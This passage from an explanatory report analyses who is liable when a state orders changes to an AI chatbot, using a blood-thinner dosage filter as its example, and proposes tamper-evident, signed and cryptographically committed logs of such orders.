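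Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings in 2026 made the paperwork even more important. One, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan by a Taliban operative who worked for Fluor, a military contractor. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured while confronting the bomber, sued Fluor. The justices ruled six to three that his claim could proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. They read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue.

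Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* reports that plaintiffs may now advance their suits by showing a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. Hiding the poisons helpline created such a gap. To prove it, the patient would compare the ministry's letter with the engineer's ticket.

The other ruling, *GEO Group v. Menocal*, concerns a company that runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees sued over its work policies, including unpaid cleaning. GEO relied on *Yearsley* (1940), under which a contractor isn't liable for doing what the government validly authorised. According to the opinion on FindLaw, this is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a contractor whose defence fails before trial must wait until the case is over to appeal. The patient would therefore have a better chance of seeing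 the order and the letters about it, even if the company eventually won.

According to Contino and Kuersten, courts have been less willing to apply the *Boyle* contractor defence outside the military, and the federal appeals court that covers California limits it to makers of military equipment. A company running a health helpline in California would probably have to rely on *Yearsley* instead.

For an order about a commercial chatbot, the developer would instead argue that federal law overrides state law. If the developer can't obey both the federal order and a duty under state injury law, the state duty gives way. The conflict has to come from the Constitution or a valid federal statute, so the developer needs to know which statute the ministry relied on.

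*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) suggests how much a court might require of a developer that blames the state. In that case, a drug manufacturer blamed federal regulators for a missing warning on its label. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer must show that it fully informed the regulator of the reasons for the warning, and that the regulator rejected the warning in a decision with the force of law. By analogy, the developer would want a letter asking permission to answer questions about missed doses, and a formal refusal. Neither document would excuse hiding the poisons helpline, because the developer could have shown the number and still obeyed the order.

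### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act offers companies much stronger protection. It lets the US president direct companies to put national defence needs first, and President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. The Act is a plausible basis for a correction said to concern national security, but a doubtful one for an order about medical advice.

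Under the Defense Production Act section reproduced in govinfo's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody is liable for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The protection under *Yearsley* is narrower, because it doesn't apply when the government had no valid authority to give. A company protected by the act therefore has much less reason to ask whether an order is lawful, and that scrutiny is one of the main benefits of sending the order through a company. The company would still have to prove that the order existed.

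This protection doesn't require the government to pay in the company's place. During the Vietnam War, the military used the act to make chemical companies produce the herbicide Agent Orange. The manufacturers settled veterans' claims for $180 million, and two of them sought reimbursement from the government for their shares. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

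### The European exemption for obeying the law

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The 1985 directive had a similar exemption for compliance with mandatory regulations issued by public authorities. An order addressed to one company may count as a legal requirement, but the text is unclear on this.

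The developer has to prove that the exemption applies, so it needs the ministry's letter. It also has to prove that the order caused the defect. It can do this for the refusal about missed doses if the ministry confirmed that its order covered them, but not for the hidden helpline number, for the same reason as in the US.

The directive also lets the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut this. The developer has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so the rule helps the patient much less if the ministry changed the chatbot through an interface.

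People who had overdosed after following the chatbot's earlier advice could also cite the ministry's order as evidence against the developer, because courts deciding whether a product was defective must take into account safety interventions by the authorities.

In Germany, the outcome of the claim against the developer also affects the claim against the state. If an official was merely negligent, section 839 makes the state liable only when the victim can't get compensation elsewhere. So if the developer has to pay, the ministry may not have to. But if the developer avoids liability by proving that it only followed the order, and the patient has no other claim against it, the patient can claim against the ministry instead. The patient still has to show that the ministry was at fault.

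### Version three: the ministry only asks

Most of the defences fail when the ministry asks for a change instead of ordering it. The company could have refused, so federal law didn't conflict with state law. *Merck v. Albrecht* would require a decision with the force of law, and a request isn't one. A request also seems unlikely to count as a "legal requirement" under the Product Liability Directive. A contractor might argue that the request authorised what it did, but an order would support that argument better.

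The company can still argue that it behaved reasonably, since following a health ministry's advice about a dangerous drug looks like ordinary care. A court would probably want to test that against the company's internal memo on why it adopted the filter and any evidence that it considered patients who had missed a dose.

The ministry is much harder to hold liable. In the US, it could still invoke the discretionary function exception, and the patient would first have to trace the filter to the call. In Germany, an informal act can make the state liable. In 1990 a court in Stuttgart held the state of Baden-Württemberg liable to the pasta maker Birkel for a wrongful public warning about its products. But Birkel could cite a published warning, which the patient doesn't have.

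So the patient may have the best chance of compensation in the version where the state's part is recorded worst. The company alone would then pay for a decision the ministry prompted. A well-advised company should therefore refuse to act on a telephone call and ask for a written order, which would also document the ministry's role.

That incentive weakens if companies expect the legislature to shield them from liability afterwards. In 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought *Hepting v. AT&T* on behalf of AT&T customers, alleging that the company had let the National Security Agency copy their internet traffic without a warrant. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case. In 2008, while an appeal was pending, Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss such claims if the attorney general certified one of several facts. These included that the company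 had received a written request describing the surveillance as lawful and authorised by the president, or that it hadn't provided the alleged help.

The judge dismissed the case in 2009. A written government request could therefore protect a company from liability even without a warrant, but the public couldn't necessarily learn whether such a request existed. If the attorney general declared that disclosure would harm national security, the court couldn't reveal which fact the certificate relied on. Customers also sued the government in *Jewel v. NSA*, but that case ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal. The customers recovered nothing in either case, although both defendants could have paid.

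### If the patient lives in another country

One state's order can change a chatbot for people in other countries, as the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 did. If the change harms someone there, that person's government might want to hold the state that gave the order responsible. It would usually start with the rules on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. These rules aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

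Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility attributes the conduct of any state organ to the state. A health ministry is an organ, so its instructions to a model and its letters or phone calls to a developer are acts of the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if an official exceeded their authority, as long as they were acting in an official capacity.

The developer isn't a state organ, so its filter normally counts as private conduct. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A formal order to block dosage advice looks like an instruction. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly, requiring effective control over the specific operation, not just general influence over the group that carried it out. A request that the developer was free to refuse is probably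 neither an instruction nor control.

The hidden helpline number is again hard to classify. Under the Commission's commentary, the question is whether unauthorised conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. An overbroad filter seems closer to incidental, but a state could reasonably argue the opposite. Investigators would need the order's exact words, much as they would under *Boyle*.

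Besides being attributable to the state, the act must breach an international obligation, and it isn't obvious which one a refusal to discuss a blood thinner would breach. The patient would usually have to try the responsible state's courts first and then persuade their own government to take up the claim. Suing the foreign ministry in the patient's own country is no easier. American law lets people sue foreign states over some injuries suffered in the US, but here too it excludes claims based on discretionary functions.

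### Is it better to have one defendant or two?

Making the state the only defendant has advantages. When a ministry changes the chatbot itself, nobody can dispute how the company read the order or who hid the helpline number. The dissenting justices in *Hencely* expected Fluor, the military contractor, to defend itself by blaming the military, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). An earlier appeals court worried that such suits often become "an exercise in finger-pointing". A state can also pay almost any judgment, but some AI start-ups can't.

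Legislatures can address the obvious objection to direct command, which is state immunity. A statute that gives a ministry a control interface could also waive immunity for injuries the interface causes, or it could instead create a compensation fund that doesn't require proof of fault, as Congress did for vaccine injuries in 1986. With a waiver, direct command might well be better for victims. Without one, an injured American patient would know that the government was responsible, but the government probably wouldn't have to pay, and governments have little reason to waive immunity voluntarily.

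The main argument for correcting AI through its developer is that this adds a second potential defendant, which has its own reason to keep records. To defend itself by arguing that it followed an order, a developer needs a precise order, a valid legal basis, proof that it did only what the order required and, in some cases, a written warning about the risks. It has to collect these before anyone is hurt. In the US, the ministry has no comparable incentive, because the discretionary function exception protects it whether or not it kept records. The developer may also have to pay for harm caused by anything it added to the order, such as blocking the helpline number.

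But better records don't necessarily bring the patient more money. If the order was precise and the company followed it faithfully, the documents that prove what happened also prove the company's defence, and the American government remains immune. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court deliberately left injured people in this position because it didn't want juries second-guessing the government's designs through suits against its contractors. Congress could fix this by making the government liable whenever a company successfully argues that it followed the order. German law already does something close to that when the official was at fault.

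The table assumes that the patient can show a legal injury, and that the new directive applies to the chatbot in Germany.

| Version | Likely defendant | Main defence | Decisive document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry instructs the model, US | The United States | Discretionary function exception | A binding rule that the official broke |
| Ministry instructs the model, Germany | The state, and perhaps the developer | The official stayed within their discretion, or owed no duty to this patient | The ministry's recorded reasons |
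| Ministry orders the developer, US | The developer | It couldn't obey both the order and state law; *Yearsley* or *Boyle* for contractors | The order and the letters about its scope |
| Ministry orders the developer, Germany | The developer, then the state if the developer only obeyed | Compliance with legal requirements | The order, compared with the engineer's ticket |
| Ministry only asks, US | The developer | It took reasonable care | The developer's memo on why it agreed |
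| Ministry only asks, Germany | The developer | The chatbot wasn't defective | The developer's tests and risk assessment |

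## Can a record be made that neither the state nor the developer can quietly alter?

Yes, such a record can be made as long as a third party holds a small piece of it. Cryptographers have known for decades how to build a tamper-evident log, which lets others detect any later alteration or deletion. A ministry and a developer could share one quite cheaply. It is much harder to make sure that people log every order and enter their real reasons.

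### How a tamper-evident log works

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a different one. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Someone who holds only the hash of a document can therefore check later whether a copy is genuine.

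To chain a log together, software hashes each entry along with the hash of the entry before it. For the second entry, the calculation is:

hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)

The table applies this to the blood-thinner order. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, while a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

| Entry | Written by | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ministry | 3 March: no dosage advice for this drug, under section 12 of the medicines act, until 1 June | none | 7a1f |
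| 2 | Ministry | 4 March: "dosage advice" includes what to do after a missed dose | 7a1f | c39e |
| 3 | Developer | 5 March: filter switched on for all users in the country | c39e | 52b8 |

Suppose that after the patient is hurt, someone at the ministry changes entry 2 so that "dosage advice" excludes missed doses. An auditor who recalculates entry 2's hash now gets e604 instead of c39e. The forger can replace the stored hash with e604, but entry 3 still records c39e as the previous hash, so the auditor finds the mismatch there. The forger then has to update entry 3 too, which changes its hash to 0d77. All three entries are now consistent, and an auditor who has only this copy will find nothing wrong.

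Other people therefore need copies of the log's latest hash, but not of its text. One hash is enough because it depends on every entry before it. If a court noted on 5 March that the log ended in 52b8, a log that ends in 0d77 can't be the same one. The court could also use its note to detect the deletion of entry 3. The chain alone wouldn't show that deletion, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

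Digital signatures make rewriting even harder. Each party keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular entry, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. If the ministry alters entry 2, it can sign the new version, but it can't produce the developer's signature on a new entry 3. The developer can't rewrite the ministry's answer either. The two could still rewrite the log together, perhaps to hide the exchange about missed doses. Having a third party hold the hash as well protects against that.

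### Proving who gave the order

The developer channel, like the direct one, needs a way to tell a real official from an impostor. US law lets technology companies give police some user data without a court order when somebody's life is in danger. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to forged emergency requests. Company staff are supposed to catch forgeries, but these requests came from a plausible sender and claimed that someone might die. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send forged emergency requests. OpenAI's rule that officials must write from a government address wouldn't stop someone who had hacked one of those accounts.

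Sometimes the impostor is a real official. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016, accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to keep eavesdropping on a love interest. A company that checked only whether the prosecutor worked for the prosecutor's office would have been satisfied. Identity and authority need separate checks, and signed orders could provide both:

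- **A key for each person.** The deputy director would sign with a key stored on a personal smart card, which avoids the problem of four people sharing a login.
- **A certificate for each office.** A trusted body would certify that the key belongs to the deputy director and list the kinds of order that office may give. Software could then reject a genuine signature on an order that falls outside those powers.
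- **A second signature.** A government lawyer would have to sign too, or a judge where the law requires one. The prosecutor would have needed a judge's key, which is much harder to fake than handwriting.
- **Expiry dates.** The filter would lapse on 1 June unless someone signed again, and an official who changed jobs would lose the power to sign. Each order would also need a unique number, so that nobody could send an old one twice.

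A signature still proves only that somebody used the key. A minister might leave the card and its PIN with an assistant, or attackers might target the body that issues the certificates. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, including the Dutch government's own, and created false certificates for Google. Somebody used one to spy on people in Iran.

Partly because of that attack, browser makers adopted public, tamper-evident logs of certificates. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new website certificates without proof of logging. Frankle and colleagues designed a similar rule for surveillance. In their system, a company hands over data only if the order carries a judge's valid signature and matches an entry the agency has already posted to a shared log.

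A rule that orders take effect only if they are logged would do more for state corrections than any other feature of the log, because an official could not correct the AI without leaving a record. The rule might work even better when the state corrects the AI directly, since an official can't talk software into making an exception. It would need a provision for emergencies when the log is down, such as letting an unlogged order run for a few hours and then lapse.

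### What should go into it

Engineers already log a lot about AI systems, mostly for their own use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions in the same chain as technical events. It defines three kinds of decision: approvals; waivers, which allow an exception to a normal control; and attestations, in which someone vouches for a fact, such as the completeness of testing. Each entry includes the person or team responsible, the reason, the systems covered, any limits, such as particular countries or users, and links to supporting documents.

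The architecture has three layers. In the first, small programs attached to the training and serving software report events automatically, while managers enter decisions through a form. The second stores everything in a hash chain. The third lets auditors check the chain, extract the history of one model, and export it as evidence. The system can also log those exports, which would create a record of who inspected what.

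Ojewale and colleagues had the internal decisions of banks and hospitals in mind, so their format has no entry type for an order from outside and no field for the legal power behind it. Both would be easy to add, because the format allows extra required fields for particular sectors. One of their example rules requires an approval on file before anyone deploys a high-risk system. A similar rule could require a signed order before the log accepts a change described as "requested by the government".

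Ojewale and colleagues provide a small open-source library with their proposal, but they report no speed or storage measurements and no trial with real auditors. They illustrate the benefits with two hypothetical cases, a mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes. Their claim that the overhead is modest is plausible, since hashing takes little computation. However, the library's checker replays the hash chain in a single file, so by itself it would not detect that someone had rewritten the whole log or deleted its last entries. They suggest anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service or having a neutral party run a shared log. One of these safeguards should be required for state corrections.

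*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) focuses more on who would be legally required to keep such records. US agencies that rely on an AI system to make rules or decide individual cases would have to maintain a "Model and System Dossier". Its change log would record any retraining or fine-tuning of the model, any changes to the data sources or the processing around it, and the reasons for them. The dossier would also name the people responsible for the system and those who can authorise changes.

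The dossier would be part of the official record of the agency's decision, so people could challenge the decision in court by arguing that the dossier was inadequate. Caputo also wants agencies to give notice of any update that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or particular groups, and to explain its expected impact. Suddenly refusing all questions about missed doses would surely count as significant. But Congress would have to go further than Caputo proposes to cover a patient helpline, which doesn't make rules or decide cases, or a commercial chatbot, which isn't the agency's system.

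The EU has already passed a law requiring logs, although the logging duties don't apply yet. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. According to the appliedAI Institute, organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

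These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

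Even then, Article 12 will mostly produce logs of what the model did, not records of orders to change it. It doesn't require logs to show who ordered a change or under which law, or to be kept in a tamper-evident format. The strictest rules cover remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result, so EU law can require a log to identify the people involved. An ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about a blood thinner, and most commercial chatbots will probably fall outside these duties.

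### How outsiders could check sealed orders

A shared log seems to be of little use if the order is secret. Frankle and colleagues, then at MIT, worked on this problem for US surveillance orders, which judges often seal. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order. The MIT team used three cryptographic tools to give the public more than a cover sheet could while revealing less about each case.

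The first tool is a *commitment*. The judge's software adds a long random string to the order, hashes the two together and publishes the hash with the seal's expiry date. Nobody can read the order from the hash. When the seal expires, the judge releases the order and the random string, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash. Without the random string, a journalist could guess the order by hashing "no dosage advice for this drug" and a few hundred similar phrases to see whether one matched.

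The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could prove that the email address in its request to a company is the same one the judge approved, while keeping the address secret. If identifying the judge's order would reveal too much, the agency can prove instead that its request matches one of a thousand recent orders, without revealing which.

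The third is *joint computation*, which lets courts add up their figures without showing them to each other. Suppose Judge A has issued 7 sealed orders and Judge B has issued 3. Each splits the figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of three higher courts:

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge A | 52 | −30 | −15 | 7 |
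| Judge B | −11 | 40 | −26 | 3 |
| Total | 41 | 10 | −41 | 10 |

Each court publishes only its own total. The totals add up to 10, the correct number of orders, but no court learns how many either judge issued. The real design uses the twelve regional federal appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of those courts is honest and has not been hacked. The courts can also use the design to compute other figures, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders for data from Google.

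Frankle and colleagues measured how long all this takes:

| Task | Performance |
|---|---|
| Prove that two sealed documents match | A proof of 287 bytes, which takes a few milliseconds to check |
| Prove a match with one of 1,000 orders | Up to a couple of minutes to create, about a third of a second to check |
| Add up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |
| Count how many judges exceeded a threshold | Tens of minutes in the largest tests, with up to about 250 judges |

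These times are easily short enough for courts that publish statistics once or twice a year. However, the test conditions were fairly favorable. One computer played all the judges, using random data, and the 20 seconds doesn't include the time judges would need to send in their figures. The proofs also depend on a one-time set-up with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The team therefore wanted several institutions to do the set-up together and destroy the numbers afterward.

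In 2018 the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, and Smith told MIT News he hoped court administrators would embrace the idea. No court seems to have announced that it uses the system.

Commitments would be fairly easy to apply to AI corrections. The ministry could publish one for a sealed order to fix a dangerous flaw, and release the text 90 days later. Zero-knowledge proofs would be less useful because the blood-thinner order describes a kind of behaviour, which can't be checked for an exact match the way an email address can. The developer could prove that it had received the order the ministry signed, and this proof would be valid even though the filter also hid the poisons helpline.

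Frankle and colleagues assume that agencies and companies may cheat but that judges will reliably log their orders. Many AI corrections involve no judge. The Commerce Secretary himself signed the June order against Anthropic, so under a similar system the public would have depended on his department to log its own order. Requiring a judge or another independent official to countersign would restore that assumption but make corrections somewhat slower.

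### What even a perfect log can miss

A log proves what people entered and roughly when, but not whether it was true. If the ministry gives "patient safety" as its reason when the chatbot had actually embarrassed the minister, the log will preserve the false reason. But the ministry can't replace that reason with a better one after the patient is hurt. Ojewale and colleagues add that a log establishes the order of events but not their cause. The company may have added the filter a day after the government's order but been planning it anyway.

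Missing entries are easier to find if both the state and the developer keep records. Auditors could then notice a filter marked as government-requested that had no matching order from the ministry, a comparison they couldn't make after the Athens wiretapping. This check fails if the ministry and the developer agree to leave out the same entry. Frankle and colleagues admit that their system can't detect such collusion. They rely instead on the criminal trial, where a judge can ask whether the evidence came from a properly logged order. Changing a chatbot produces no evidence for a trial, so no judge would ask about the order unless someone was hurt and sued. Informal requests would also go undetected, since a company that calls a change its own policy doesn't need an order.

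People also change how they work once they know that someone is recording it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use that term for the way organisations rearrange themselves around the records they have to produce. They surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets and reversed them after the audit.

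A tamper-evident log would have exposed those colleagues, because it would have kept both sets of changes. But staff who know this might enter misleading figures from the start. An official who has to choose a reason from a menu may pick "public safety" every time, and one who dislikes the signing procedure may telephone the developer instead, which becomes more tempting as the logging rules get stricter.

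Survey respondents also reported benefits from record-keeping. Of the 58 who said it had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. The survey was conducted online, mostly among people with no more than five years' experience, and didn't study ministries that give orders to AI companies. It is good evidence that evasion happens, but not of how common it would be when states correct AI.

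Detailed logs can also harm privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts, who warned that logging can itself become surveillance. Their example of a medical AI agent resembles the blood-thinner case, since someone has to be able to audit the agent, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. The privacy problem is worse if nobody can delete entries from the log, especially where patients have a legal right to have their data erased.

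The usual solution is to put only a hash of each conversation in the permanent log and store the conversation elsewhere, under tighter access rules, so the developer can delete it when the law requires. The remaining hash proves that the conversation existed, but it is useless to a snooper and of little help to an investigator. Records of orders rarely contain patients' data, so there is much less reason to delete them, and a ministry could keep them for years after the conversations are gone.

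Jenkins and colleagues also conclude that audit trails are necessary for human oversight but not sufficient, because the person responsible must have the authority to act on them. Someone else may also control the logs that this person needs. The wider research community seems to agree at least that audit trails are necessary. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

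### Who should hold the log

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Already has the order and the reasons; public-records law may apply | Could rewrite the whole chain, or refuse access |
| The developer | Knows what changed and when | Could lose or delete the log, or keep quiet to please a government |
| A court | Independent of both, and used to keeping sealed papers | May forget about them, and usually acts only when someone brings a case |
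| Several parties together | No single holder can alter the log unnoticed | Needs agreed rules and somebody to compare the copies |

If the ministry holds the only copy, hashing adds very little, because the ministry can recalculate every hash after changing an entry. Signatures from the developer would help, but the developer may never see an order when the state corrects the AI directly. The control interface could automatically send the developer a hash of each order. The developer would then hold proof of an order it couldn't read, which would protect the state's secrecy far better than sending the text.

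A record held only by the developer is no safer than one held only by the state. Vodafone wiped access logs during a routine upgrade in Greece, and Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its written reports despite having excellent video. Companies also go bankrupt or get sold. A court is probably the best single custodian, but Judge Smith's complaint about forgotten seals suggests that it needs automatic reminders. Outsiders could supply these if each seal's expiry date were publicly logged. Courts also have national limits, so a patient in another country might have no right to see anything that an American court held.

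Frankle and colleagues leave open whether the log is spread among all the participants, run by a smaller and more trusted group such as the appeals courts, or run by a single body. For state corrections, it makes sense to keep the text separate from the hashes. The ministry would keep the full text of every order, and the developer would keep the full text of those it may read. A court or an inspector with security clearance would keep a sealed copy of everything. The latest hash reveals nothing about the orders, so it could go to anyone who wanted it, including the national audit office, a university library and a few newspapers.

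Publishing a hash only when there is a new order would reveal the order's timing, which could itself be sensitive. If a new hash is published on a fixed schedule, such as every day at noon, whether or not anyone has given an order, outsiders can't tell which days had orders. A defence ministry could also do this without disclosing any instructions.

When copies differ, the hashes that outsiders collected will usually show which version is the original, but someone has to compare them. Browser companies check certificates automatically because a false one endangers their own users. Nobody has an equally strong reason to compare a ministry's log of chatbot orders with a developer's, so the law would have to assign that job to someone, such as the audit office, and fund it.
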